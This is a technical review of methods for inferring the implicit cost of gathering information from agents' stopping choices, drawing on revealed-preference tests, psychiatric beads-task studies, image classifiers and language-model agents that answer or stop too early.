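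Suppose each clue is 70% reliable, but an agent with a cost of 0.04 per query believes the figure is 95%. If it judged the clues correctly, it would wait for a lead of 2. Instead, it is 95% sure after one clue and expects that waiting for a lead of 2 would raise its accuracy to 99.7%. That is a gain of 0.047 for about 1.21 more queries, or 0.039 per query, which is slightly less than 0.04, so it stops. An engineer who assumes the agent knows the true reliability will infer a cost of at least 0.059, nearly 50% higher than the agent's actual cost.

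An agent with almost no cost may also stop at a lead of 1 if it looks only one query ahead. The next clue agrees with the first with probability 0.58, which raises accuracy to 0.845, and disagrees with probability 0.42, which leaves a tie and an accuracy of 0.5. The average is 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70, the same as the agent's current accuracy. One more clue has no value on its own because it can't reverse the decision, so any positive cost makes the agent stop.

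The agent sees the value of continuing when it looks two queries ahead, because a third clue can break the tie if the second disagrees with the first. Continuing in this way raises accuracy to 0.784 and takes an average of 1.42 more queries. That is a gain of 0.059 per query, which is the limit in the table. Dong and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when to ask a user, but it values only one question at a time. An agent that used it would weigh costs and benefits explicitly and still stop too soon in this example, at a lead of 1, even if queries were nearly free.

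### Inferring costs without seeing the evidence

So far the engineer has needed to know how strong each clue was. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) drops that requirement. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's costs or rewards from its behavior. Most methods assume that the agent behaves optimally and then look for the rewards, but Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy first test whether the behavior could be optimal.

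In the general version of their theorem, the observer has only the data from Caplin and Dean's test, namely the prior and, for many runs, the true state and the final action. The agent works in several environments, which differ in s_m(x, a), the cost of taking final action a in environment m when the true state is x. These *stopping costs* represent how bad each mistake is. The prior, the reliability of the evidence and the cost of continuing must be the same in every environment.

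Observing an agent in one environment would not be enough to estimate its costs. An agent that picks the right folder 70% of the time might be careless with good evidence or careful with poor evidence, and some choice of costs is consistent with either explanation. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy compare this to watching a shopper at a single set of prices, where some sensible utility function explains any purchase.

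With several environments, the observer can check the agent's strategies against each other. Let μ_m be the agent's strategy in environment m, and let J(μ, s) be the expected total cost of strategy μ, made up of the cost of continuing and the cost of the final action. The agent passes if some set of stopping costs satisfies

J(μ_m, s_m) ≤ J(μ_n, s_m) for all m and n,

and if every final action is the best one given the agent's belief. In each environment, the agent must do at least as well with its own strategy as it would have done with a strategy it used elsewhere. This is a weaker demand than true optimality, because an agent can pass even if a strategy it never tried would have beaten all the ones it used.

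The observer can't compute J directly without seeing the evidence. But the theorem, which Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy take from Caplin and Dean's work, says that suitable costs exist if and only if the choices satisfy NIAS and NIAC for some stopping costs. In the previous section the engineer set the payoffs. Here they are unknowns, and the observer searches for values that satisfy the inequalities. For each solution, a further set of inequalities limits C_m, the total that the agent expects to spend on gathering evidence in environment m:

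G(p_m, s_m) + C_m ≤ G(p_n, s_m) + C_n.

G(p_n, s_m) is the expected cost of the final action in environment m if the agent has the information it revealed in environment n. The result is again a set of possible costs, even with unlimited data. Krishnamurthy (2025) argues in a later monograph, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, that such sets are more useful than a single best estimate because an observer can still use them to predict what the agent will do next.

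Without further restrictions, too many explanations satisfy the inequalities. If a wrong deletion is no worse for the agent than a right one, no change of action or strategy can improve anything, and all the inequalities hold. Indifference to mistakes can therefore explain any record. An engineer can rule it out by fixing the stakes, which leads back to Caplin and Dean's test, or by counting queries.

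### What query logs add

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's second theorem deals with Wald's problem, in which every query costs the same. They set that cost to 1, so they can express the harm of a mistake as a number of queries. The observer also knows the average number of queries in each environment.

The inequalities become simple if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Let e_m be the share of wrong deletions in environment m, N_m the average number of queries, and L_m the cost of a mistake. Then for every pair of environments,

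e_m L_m + N_m ≤ e_n L_m + N_n.

Suppose the logs show that an agent makes 30% errors with 1 query in one environment, and 15.5% errors with 3.45 queries in a second. In the first environment, it accepted 14.5 percentage points more errors to save 2.45 queries, so it treats a mistake there as costing at most 2.45/0.145 = 16.9 queries. In the second, it made the extra queries to avoid those errors, so a mistake there costs at least 16.9 queries. If the agent makes 7.3% errors with 6.41 queries in a third environment, the same reasoning shows that a mistake in the second costs at most 36 queries. These are the agents from the table, but the engineer no longer has to know that the clues were 70% reliable. If a mistake in the second environment really costs 1, the cost per query is between 1/36 = 0.028 and 1/16.9 = 0.059, as before.

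The division is valid only if the agent assigns the mistake a harm of 1, because the data determine only the ratio between the harm of a mistake and the cost of a query.

The engineer also can't tell from the logs whether an agent has false beliefs about its evidence. The earlier agent, which puts the cost of a query at 0.04 and thinks the clues are 95% reliable, stops at a lead of 1 when the stakes are 1 and waits for a lead of 2 when they are 1.1. It passes the test, but the engineer calculates a cost of between 0.059 and 0.065, a narrow range that excludes the true cost of 0.04.

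Logs that include the content of each clue can rule out some explanations of why an agent stopped. An agent that always reads exactly three files will continue when one answer leads by one clue after the first file, but stop at the same lead if the third file contradicts the other two. An agent with a constant cost per query should make the same decision both times, so this behavior is evidence against a constant cost. It could still come from a cost that rises with each query or from a rule of reading three files.

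Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tested the method on simulated agents that solve the stopping problem correctly. With three environments and 100,000 runs, the true costs of mistakes lay inside the estimated set, as the theorem guarantees. They then simulated 100 environments with four possible states, ten million runs, and costs drawn at random between 4 and 10. They computed a single estimate for each cost, choosing values that satisfied the inequalities by a wide margin while penalizing large values. The estimates were off by 4.2% overall, whereas guessing 7 every time would be off by about 24%. But 4.2% is the best result over a range of penalties, and finding the best penalty required knowing the true costs.

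They also study a search problem in which different checks have different costs. The agent searches places one at a time until it finds a target, and the best policy is always to look where the chance of success per unit of cost is highest. The observer can estimate the places' relative costs from how often the agent looks in each one. Applied to an AI agent, this method might show that the agent treats a message to the user as several times as costly as a web search. It can't show why an agent stops early, because the model assumes that the searcher continues until it finds the target.

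With a limited number of runs, chance can make a good agent fail the test or a bad one pass. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy measure how close the verdict is by ε, the smallest change in the observed frequencies, in squared distance, that would reverse it. If there are M environments and X states, and the engineer records K runs for each combination, their bound on the probability of a wrong verdict contains the factor

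exp(−εK / (MX)).

Establishing a violation half as large takes four times as many runs. In the simulation with 100 environments, each environment needed more than about 1,000 runs to meet a condition that the bounds require. When the test also uses query counts, the observer must know the longest time the agent could continue, which a step limit in the agent's software would provide. The bounds assume independent runs, so they would not apply to an agent that remembers earlier runs.

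### Jumping to conclusions

Psychologists have argued for years about whether people who stop early find information costly. Much of the argument is about the *beads task*. An experimenter shows the participant two jars with opposite mixtures of two colors, say 60:40 and 40:60, then secretly picks one and draws beads from it. The participant can ask for another bead or say which jar the beads came from. People with schizophrenia tend to decide after fewer beads than healthy people, and psychologists call a decision after one or two beads "jumping to conclusions". A popular hypothesis was that they expect further sampling to cost them more, for example because they find uncertainty hard to bear.

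Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues (2011) tested this hypothesis with two models in *Bayesian modelling of Jumping-to-Conclusions bias in delusional patients*. One calculated the potential costs of each decision, and the other compared the participant's certainty with a fixed threshold. To the researchers' surprise, paranoid participants differed from controls mainly because their decisions were noisier, not because they perceived a higher cost of sampling.

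In the cost-based model, a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(Q / T),

where Q is the action's expected value and T is the noise. If T is close to zero, the person nearly always takes the best action, and if T is very large, all actions are equally likely. Noise shortens the search because a person has to choose "another bead" again and again to keep going, but has to choose a jar only once to end it. Someone who means to see 20 beads, but names a jar by accident 10% of the time after each one, will see fewer than nine on average.

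According to *Reflection impulsivity in binge drinking*, which reuses the model, the noise parameter also measures how much distant outcomes influence present choices. People who will choose erratically later have less to gain from information now, so the parameter captures some of the short-sightedness of the agent that looks only one query ahead. Moutoussis and colleagues also define noise relative to how much the person wants to get the task right. The participants had no money or points at stake, so a person who didn't care much about the jars would have looked noisy.

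Ermakova, Gileadi and colleagues (2019), including Moutoussis, used the same cost-based model in *Cost Evaluation During Decision-Making in Patients at Early Stages of Psychosis* and came to the opposite conclusion. They studied 31 people with early symptoms of psychosis and 31 healthy volunteers. They replaced the jars with lakes and the beads with black and gold fish in a 60:40 ratio, and participants could see up to 20 fish. The experiment had four conditions of ten trials each.

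| Condition | Fish seen by patients | Fish seen by volunteers | Fish seen by an ideal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No points, only "correct" or "incorrect" | 8.1 | 12.0 | 20 |
| 100 points won or lost | 9.2 | 12.7 | 20 |
| The same, with each extra fish costing 5 points | 4.1 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| The same, with the price rising by 5 points per fish | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1 |

In the condition with points but no price, the estimated average cost of a fish was 3.0 points for patients and 0.005 for volunteers. The noise estimates were similar, 2.9 and 3.6. Patients with more severe symptoms had higher estimated costs, but not significantly higher noise. Ermakova and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found noise because its patients had long-standing illness and lower IQs. Their task also kept all the fish on the screen, which may have helped patients with poor memory.

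The case for a higher cost is weaker than those averages suggest. When Ermakova and colleagues fitted everyone as a single group, the median patient's cost in the same condition was only 0.14 points, compared with 0.04 for the median volunteer. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the patients' average. Eight patients and two volunteers jumped to conclusions in all four conditions. For someone who always decides after the first fish, the lead calculation gives a cost of at least about 6.5 points per fish but no upper limit, so that person's estimate depends heavily on the model's other assumptions.

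The estimated cost also did not behave like a stable private cost. If patients added 3 points of their own to any official price, their total should have been about 8 when each fish cost 5 points, but the model estimated 5.2, almost exactly the official price. The volunteers' estimate was only 1.6, and they looked at more fish than the ideal agent. The patients' average number of fish in that condition was closer to the ideal.

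Cost and noise are hard to separate in this task. Across participants, the two estimates correlated at 0.7 in the condition without points. Ermakova and colleagues argue against noise partly because participants' numbers of draws were very consistent within each condition. But their measure of consistency compares differences within people to differences between people, so it can be high just because some people always look at many more fish than others. An engineer could measure an agent's noise more directly by giving it the same clues in the same order in many fresh runs, whereas a person would remember the clues from earlier runs.

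In *A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia*, Baker, Konova and colleagues (2019) changed the task to observe beliefs as well as choices. Their 24 patients and 21 healthy participants started each trial with $30, paid $0.30 per bead and lost $15 for naming the wrong jar. Before every decision, they stated the probability that they were drawing from a particular jar. The session lasted at least 30 minutes however quickly people guessed. Baker and colleagues point out that in the usual unpaid version, guessing early saves time and effort and carries no penalty, so it may be sensible.

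Under these conditions, patients with more severe delusions drew more beads than other patients. Their stated probabilities showed that this was because they held on to beliefs formed early in the trial and so took longer to become confident. With the 60:40 jars, they were about as confident when they guessed as patients with milder delusions were. If the experimenters had recorded only the number of beads, they might have concluded that these patients assigned a low cost to information. After adjusting for delusions, Baker and colleagues found that patients as a whole drew fewer beads than healthy participants, with preliminary evidence that this was related to how patients valued the options. But the difference was no longer significant after they also controlled for other characteristics, chiefly socioeconomic status.

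Rapp, Ashinoff and colleagues (2024), in *Transdiagnostic Anxiety-Related Increases in Information Sampling are Associated With Altered Valuation*, used the same paid task with 35 people who had anxiety or compulsive disorders and 23 who had neither. They modeled each person's beliefs from the stated probabilities, then estimated a subjective cost per bead on top of the $0.30. More anxious people drew more beads, most clearly when the jars were 90:10 and the evidence was strong. A lower estimated cost of drawing accounted for this, rather than differences in how people updated their beliefs. Rapp and colleagues note that they can't distinguish a lower cost of drawing from a higher cost of being wrong, because the model assumed that a mistake cost everyone exactly $15. An anxious participant who dreads mistakes would draw extra beads even if each bead felt as costly to them as to anyone else.

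## The view that agents carry an implicit cost of information

Suppose an engineer watches an agent on hundreds of jobs like the one with the log folders, and all its choices fit the rule that it asks a question only when it expects to gain more than 0.30 from the reply. If each question actually costs 0.05, the agent's implicit information cost is the difference, 0.25 per question.

The engineer could use that number in place of a long record of choices, and to predict choices the agent hasn't made yet. If the agent is 80% sure of its folder, it should start asking when a right deletion is worth more than 1.5. If it is 95% sure, the threshold should be 6. The developer could also use the number to fix the agent. A reward of 0.25 per question would cancel the implicit cost, and the agent would then ask exactly when a question is worth its real price, whatever its confidence and the stakes.

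Supporters of this view don't have to find the cost inside the agent. By Caplin and Dean's theorem, choices that satisfy NIAS and NIAC are those an optimizer would make under some cost of information. The fitted cost is useful if it still fits when the incentives change. Lipnowski and Ravid study this use in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022). They start from a known cost, work out what it implies about an agent's choices, and develop a test of whether choices from a collection of menus fit that cost.

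Machines are in some ways better subjects for these tests than people. As Caplin, Martin and Marx point out in *Modeling Machine Learning* (2025), an experimenter can set a learning algorithm's exact rewards but has to infer what a person wants. Developers also routinely record an algorithm's predictions alongside the correct answers, which is the state-dependent choice data the theorem requires.

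No published study appears to have run the full test, which varies the stakes, on language-model agents' decisions to stop gathering evidence. The closest evidence comes from studies of classifiers, programs that sort images or texts into categories.

### A pneumonia classifier under three weightings

CheXNeXt is a neural network that detects diseases in chest X-rays. Training such a network means adjusting its internal parameters in small steps to reduce a *loss*, a score that is higher when the predictions are worse. Caplin, Martin and Marx trained a version that gives each X-ray a score a between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. The loss was

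−β ln a if the X-ray showed pneumonia, and −(1 − β) ln(1 − a) if it did not.

The weight β sets how much each kind of mistake counts. At β = 0.9, missing a case of pneumonia counts nine times as much as an equally confident false alarm, and at β = 0.99 it counts 99 times as much. Developers often use large weights when one category is rare, and only 1.27% of the 112,120 X-rays in this data set carry the label "pneumonia".

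Caplin, Martin and Marx used weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. They trained about 400 networks with each weight (their appendix gives 480). For each X-ray, they averaged the scores of 96 networks that had not trained on it, so that chance differences between training runs would mostly cancel out.

NIAS holds if the scores are the best ones given what the networks learned. When the evidence in an X-ray supports a probability γ of pneumonia, the score with the lowest expected loss is

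a = βγ / (1 − β − γ + 2βγ).

At β = 0.99, an X-ray with the average risk of 1.27% should therefore get a score of 0.56. That score minimizes the expected loss, even though it is far above the patient's actual risk. The networks' scores followed this curve closely under all three weightings. Caplin, Martin and Marx think the averaging probably helped, because single networks are often overconfident and one on its own might not pass.

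The other tests concern what the networks learned. The table gives the average loss, multiplied by 100, for each combination of information and weighting, with the scores adjusted to suit the weighting.

| Weight that determines the loss | Information learned at 0.7 | Information learned at 0.9 | Information learned at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
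| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The information learned at a weighting of 0.7 gives the lowest loss for every weighting. If training picked the best information within a fixed capacity, each weighting would instead do best with the information learned under it. Networks trained at 0.99 had a loss of 1.370, and would have had 1.365 with the information from 0.7. The differences are below half a percent but statistically significant (p = 0.001), so Caplin, Martin and Marx reject the fixed-capacity model.

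NIAC allows such differences as long as no reshuffling of the information lowers the total loss. The decisive comparison is between 0.7 and 0.9, but the figures in the table are too rounded to show the result. In units of 0.00001, giving the 0.9 networks the information from 0.7 would lower their loss by 2.529, while giving the 0.7 networks the information from 0.9 would raise theirs by 2.548. The swap would raise the total loss by 0.019, so the data satisfy NIAC.

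The data pass very narrowly. When Caplin, Martin and Marx randomly redrew their sample of X-rays many times, the condition held in only 53% of the new samples. The experiment therefore fails to reject costly learning, which is weaker than confirming it. They defend the test's power by noting that any other assignment of the three information structures to the three weightings would have failed. But that is true of any data that pass without a tie, because NIAC holds only when the observed assignment has the lowest total loss. The three structures can be assigned to the three weightings in six ways, so random matching would pass about one time in six.

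### Pseudo-costs

The cost that fits these results is a *pseudo-cost*, an implicit information cost fitted to an algorithm. Caplin, Martin and Marx write that pseudo-costs "may not have any relationship with any real resource costs" of running the algorithm. They compare pseudo-costs to implicit regularization, in which training favors simple solutions as if the loss contained an extra penalty for complexity.

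The kind of comparison that gave bounds for the folder agent also bounds the pseudo-cost. The information learned at β = 0.7 gave the 0.7 networks a loss 2.548 lower than the information learned at 0.9 would have, so it can cost at most 2.548 more. It would have lowered the 0.9 networks' loss by 2.529, but they did not learn it, so it must cost at least 2.529 more. By the same reasoning, the information learned at 0.9 costs between 4.463 and 9.938 more than the information learned at 0.99. Networks trained at a lower β behave as if better information were worth its higher cost. Caplin, Martin and Marx find this sensible, because a lower β gives more weight to X-rays without pneumonia, which are far more common.

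Proponents of this view claim that a network's predictions look *as if* they came from an optimizer with a cost of information, not that the network actually compares costs and benefits. Economists model shoppers in the same way, without describing their neurons. Proponents prefer this approach because the workings of a modern network are too complex to analyze directly. People dispute whether it matters if an agent really has such a cost or only behaves as if it does, but the experiment doesn't depend on the answer.

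### Offsetting the cost

The information learned at the lowest weight was the best for every purpose, so a developer might do better still by training without any weights. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained some networks with one category weighted 99 to 1 and others with equal weights, then adjusted the second group's scores to reflect the same priorities.

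For pneumonia, the networks trained with equal weights had a weighted loss of 0.749, which was 7% lower than the 0.805 of the networks trained to reduce that loss. Training with equal weights also lowered the average loss in all seven comparisons, by 1.4% to 27%. These comparisons covered several lung and heart conditions as well as photographs of everyday objects. Decisions improved less. The score for correct pneumonia diagnoses rose from 0.292 to 0.309, but the scores for two of the other conditions didn't change.

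Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating what a network learns from how it uses what it learned. A weight of 99 to 1 pushes nearly all scores toward 1. If the probability of pneumonia is 20%, the best score is 0.96, and if it is 60%, the best score is 0.99. Learning to distinguish these patients hardly changes the network's scores, so training provides little incentive to do it, unlike training with equal weights.

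This is the best evidence that developers can offset a pseudo-cost, because changing the incentives recovered information that training had left unlearned. But a pseudo-cost differs from an ordinary cost in how it responds to larger incentives. People who find counting balls tedious count more carefully when the reward is larger, as Dean and Neligh's students did. Autor and colleagues point out that making all the weights larger would not help a network, because engineers would compensate by changing the size of the training steps. Adam, the optimizer that Caplin, Martin and Marx used, makes most of this adjustment automatically, since it scales its steps to the recent size of the gradients.

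Suppose that multiplying every loss by ten leaves what the network learns unchanged. The 0.9 networks would now pass up a gain of 25.29 from the information learned at 0.7, so that information would have to cost at least 25.29 more than the information they learned themselves. The behavior of the original 0.7 networks implies that the same difference is at most 2.548. No fixed pseudo-cost satisfies both conditions, so data that included the larger losses would fail NIAC. The three weightings changed which mistakes mattered more, but for an agent deciding whether to ask a question, what usually varies is how much a mistake matters at all. This pseudo-cost would probably predict the effect of that variation incorrectly.

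### A cost of learning is not a cost of asking

The pseudo-cost also applies to the network's training rather than its later use. Caplin, Martin and Marx state that they model the choices of the training procedure. After training, CheXNeXt processes each X-ray once and produces a score. It can't order a second scan or consult the patient's records, so there is no early stop for the pseudo-cost to explain.

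Knowing how hard it was for an agent to learn before a task doesn't tell an engineer how readily it will gather evidence during the task. A radiologist who studied too little at medical school because studying was tiresome may still order every scan that could help a patient, while another who studied hard may hate waiting for scans. Similarly, a language model that learned little about server logs during training may still ask the user about every ambiguous folder.

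The two may be connected if developers reward a model for finishing quickly, but that would be a penalty for asking that the developers chose, and an experimenter would have to vary it to measure its effect. Caplin, Martin and Marx suggest a different extension, checking whether pseudo-costs track actual computing resources. For example, training might run for more passes through the data under some losses than others. The pseudo-cost would then at least correspond to something measurable, though it would still have happened before anyone used the network.

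### Four language models and garbled text

In *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory*, Zhao and Abdi (2026) apply the idea to trained language models. They asked GPT-5.2, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 2.0 to label social media comments as hate speech or not. The comments ranged over eleven noise levels, from clean text to text in which every word had scrambled, replaced, missing or extra characters. Each model labeled 400 comments, half of them hateful, at each level.

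Zhao and Abdi assume the Shannon cost, which has one unknown, the cost per unit of information. In their model, garbling hides the hateful content of some comments, and the language model then chooses how much attention to give to what remains visible. They fit six numbers to the 44 accuracy figures. Two describe how quickly noise hides hateful content, and the other four are each language model's ratio of reward to unit cost. They set the reward to 1 for every model so that they can calculate each unit cost from its ratio.

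On clean text, their model reduces to the Shannon formula for two equally likely states. With the reward fixed at 1, each fitted cost therefore corresponds to exactly one level of accuracy, listed in the third column of the table.

| Model | Fitted unit cost, 400 comments per noise level | Clean-text accuracy that this cost implies | Fitted unit cost, larger sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.559 | 86% | 0.461 |
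| GPT-5.2 | 0.625 | 83% | 0.345 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.680 | 81% | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.850 | 76% | 0.596 |

The costs rank the models in the same order as their accuracy. Zhao and Abdi interpret a higher cost as a sign that a model pays less attention to the text. But a model that misses slang or coded insults would also make more mistakes and have a higher fitted cost, even if it used every word as fully as it could.

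Only a change in the reward could distinguish between these explanations, and the reward never changed. Zhao and Abdi acknowledge that NIAC "imposes no constraint" on their data, and therefore don't test it. This is because when the payoffs are the same in every problem, a given piece of information is worth the same in each, so reshuffling information between problems can't change its total value. The models did pass NIAS, which means they made reasonable use of the information they had gathered, but a model with fixed capacity and no cost of information would pass it too.

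Under the Shannon cost, if GPT-5.2 has a unit cost of 0.625, doubling its reward should raise its accuracy on clean text from 83% to 96%. A further experiment could test this. If its accuracy stayed the same, the fitted cost would only be another measure of accuracy. The predicted 83% is already somewhat low, because GPT-5.2 labeled 88.5% of the clean comments correctly.

Zhao and Abdi's best evidence that the cost belongs to the model is that it stays fairly stable when the noise changes. Across three mixtures of scrambling, replacing, deleting and inserting in the larger sample, the cost for GPT-5.2 stayed between 0.345 and 0.399, and the costs for the other models were also fairly stable. The fitted noise parameters changed much more, as they should if the method separates the noise from the model. But with the same mixture of noise, the cost for GPT-5.2 was 45% lower in the larger sample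 than in the smaller one, which put it ahead of GPT-3.5. A private cost of reading should not depend so much on which comments the researchers picked.

Submitting the comments in batches adds another difficulty. The researchers found that one hateful comment made a model more likely to label its neighbors hateful, so they filled each batch with comments that had the same correct label. A model could then use the clearer comments in a batch as clues to the garbled ones, which would raise its accuracy and lower its fitted cost.

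### Inferring the payoffs along with the cost

Krishnamurthy's research group has also applied its method, which infers payoffs and information costs together, to classifiers. The method works on systems whose goals nobody has written down, but its test is much easier to pass than one that uses known payoffs.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, studied 200 networks with five designs. The networks sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. For the main test, the "environments" were stages of training, with one network trained for 10 passes through the data, the next for 20, and so on up to 200. All five designs passed the test by a margin that Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy consider large.

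Passing the NIAC test means little here, as two hypothetical networks show. In a task with two equally likely answers, one network is right 60% of the time after short training, and the other is right 85% of the time after long training. If a right answer is worth 1 to the first network and 10 to the second, NIAC holds, and the better information costs between 0.25 and 2.5 more. If the payoffs are swapped, NIAC fails. An experimenter who had set the payoffs would have to accept either result, but an observer who infers them can always choose the first assignment, so a rise in accuracy can never count against the theory. The researchers in this experiment also decided how long each network trained, so the networks made no stopping decisions.

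With 20 networks and ten classes, the search can adjust 2,020 numbers. To exclude the trivial solution in which mistakes don't affect the payoff, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy look for solutions that satisfy the conditions by a margin. They also compute the simplest set of payoffs that fits, and interpret it as the network's priorities. For a design called VGG16, they conclude that classifying trucks correctly (payoff 171) had about 100 times the priority of classifying ships correctly (payoff 1.4).

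Their results cast doubt on that reading. They trained each design on three schedules, which differed only in whether the training step size halved every 20, 30 or 40 passes. On the second schedule, the payoffs for VGG16 were 12 for trucks and 146 for ships. Such a small change is unlikely to have reversed the network's priorities. More likely, many sets of payoffs fit about equally well, and the rule for picking the simplest one selects different sets on different schedules.

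The fitted model did predict some new behavior. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy trained networks on images with eleven levels of added noise, fitted payoffs and costs, and predicted accuracy at the noise levels halfway between them. The average error was below six percentage points for every network design and image class. That is a real success at forecasting, but the natural benchmark is the average accuracy of the networks trained at the two neighboring levels, which requires neither payoffs nor costs. A harder test would be to predict accuracy at noise levels outside the original range, or after a change in the loss.

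Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, apply the same method to language models. They motivate it by comparing rational inattention to the "attention" mechanism in these models, which gives different weights to different words. The parallel is loose, because a standard language model computes a weight for every word in its input and so saves no computation by giving a word little weight.

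In one experiment, GPT-4o mini read product reviews and reported whether each one recommended the product, praised its durability or said that it met expectations. The eight possible combinations of answers were the actions, the hidden state was whether the product was good or bad, and the environments were the reviewers' star ratings. The payoffs Jain and Krishnamurthy recovered barely differed between good and bad products for one-star reviews, but differed more as the rating rose.

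The star ratings changed what the model read but not what it could gain. One-star reviews probably sound much the same whether the product is good or bad, and the estimated payoffs may simply reflect this. The theorem also assumes that information costs the same in every environment, but the ratings may change how easily the model can learn about the product from the text. Jain and Krishnamurthy recognize that trivial payoffs can pass the test. Like Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, they choose the payoffs that pass by the widest margin, but they note that nothing guarantees these are close to the true ones.

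### What a test on stopping decisions would need

The agent would first need a real choice between acting and gathering more evidence, which none of these classifiers had. The experimenter would then have to vary the stakes while keeping the available evidence and its cost the same. The stakes would have to differ because otherwise an optimal agent would behave the same way in every environment, as Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy explain in their earlier work on stopping.

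The engineer could test the folder agent that reads files for clues. Suppose it waits for a lead of 2 when a right deletion is worth 1, which implies a cost per file between 0.028 and 0.059. For almost any cost in that range, the agent should wait for a lead of 3 when a right deletion is worth 2, and a lead of 1 when it is worth a half. The engineer can write these predictions down before running the new tasks. The experiments on classifiers included no such advance predictions for changes in stakes.

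The same set-up can test the claim that developers can offset the cost. If the agent's total cost is 0.04 per file, a reward of 0.02 per file should change its stopping point as much as doubling the stakes. An agent that responds to one but not the other doesn't have a stable cost in the sense the theory requires. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that revealed-preference results for language models depend on the prompt and the model version, so the engineer should also repeat the test with different wordings.

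*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) comes closer to this design. It infers the relative costs that language models place on making mistakes and on escalating, which means handing a decision to someone else. It also measures the models' beliefs, which matters because an agent that underestimates the value of information can still pass every test above.

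## The view that agents expect too little from more information

An agent may skip a question because it underestimates the value of the reply, even if it places no hidden cost on asking. Suppose asking costs 0.05 and the reply is worth 0.2. If the agent estimates the reply's value at only 0.03, it won't ask. On this view, the agent would ask if its estimate were accurate, so its developer should correct its estimates instead of rewarding it for asking.

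An agent can undervalue a question in at least four ways. It may be overconfident in its present answer. It may expect an unhelpful reply, for example because it thinks the user will be confused or careless. It may fail to notice that an alternative exists, as when it finds one folder of old logs and never lists the directory that holds a second. Or it may look only one step ahead and miss the value of evidence that helps only when combined with later evidence.

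Suppose an engineer knows that the agent has an 80% chance of picking the right log folder, that the user's reply would identify the right folder, and that the true cost of asking is 0.05. The engineer raises the stakes until the agent asks, then calculates the cost of asking that would explain why it asked at that point.

| The agent's error | Value it puts on the reply, per unit of stakes | Stakes above which it asks | Cost the engineer infers |
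|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| It thinks it is 97% sure | 0.03 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| It thinks the reply will be right only 82% of the time | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| It hasn't noticed the second folder | 0 | never asks | no fixed cost fits |

Overconfidence and pessimism both look like a high cost of asking. Failing to notice an alternative looks different, because the agent gives its folder a probability of 1 and so expects to gain nothing from a reply, whatever the stakes. Looking only one step ahead can have the same effect. In the earlier example with file clues, a single clue couldn't reverse the decision of an agent with a lead of one clue, so the agent saw no value in reading one more file, however large the reward for a correct deletion.

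### Answering on poor evidence

Search agents often answer before they have found good evidence. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, examined 28,493 runs in which small language models searched for the answers to factual questions. Their benchmark, SeekBench, rates whether the results of each search are clear and whether they are sufficient to answer the question. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with no special training in search, answered without ever finding evidence that was both clear and sufficient in 63% of runs. The figure was 35% for four agents trained to search through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

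An appendix to the same paper gives a much higher figure for the trained agents, 76.5%, which later work has quoted. Both figures could be right if 76.5% is the share of early answers among runs that never reached good evidence. Those runs would then make up 46% of the total. But Shao and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they clearly define only the 35% figure.

The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, and 8.4% when they answered early, without good evidence. Shao and colleagues call the early answers overconfident, but they didn't measure the agents' confidence. An agent that knew its evidence was poor and found searching costly would have answered just as early.

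SeekBench also counts every answer based on poor evidence as an error, whatever another search would have cost. Suppose good evidence raises the chance of a right answer by 23 percentage points, and the next search has a one in four chance of finding it. That search then raises the chance of a right answer by about 6 percentage points on average, so stopping is a mistake only if the search costs less than about 6% of the value of a right answer. The true gain may be smaller, because questions with good evidence may be easier.

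### Alternatives the agent never considers

More recent agents also stop early, often because they settle on the first plausible reading of a task. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changes to software projects and reports of gaps in the user documentation. The agents had to decide whether the documentation needed an update and, if so, write it. The researchers read the logs of 1,267 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 33% of runs, the agent never looked at the decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead. In 30%, it stopped at the first suitable page and left other affected pages out of date. In 27%, it committed early to a narrow interpretation of the task. A run could have more than one of these faults.

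In one recurring mistake, the agent searched the documentation for a feature, found nothing, and concluded that the maintainers had left it out on purpose. The search would also have found nothing if they had merely forgotten to document it. An agent that considered only the first explanation would see no reason to investigate further.

The agents' effort was also almost unrelated to the difficulty of the task, with a rank correlation of about 0.03 whether the researchers measured effort in text processed or in actions taken. One would expect this from agents that can't tell how much they are missing. But a log shows what an agent read, and rarely why it stopped reading. An agent that suspected other pages needed changes but didn't think it worthwhile to check them could leave much the same log.

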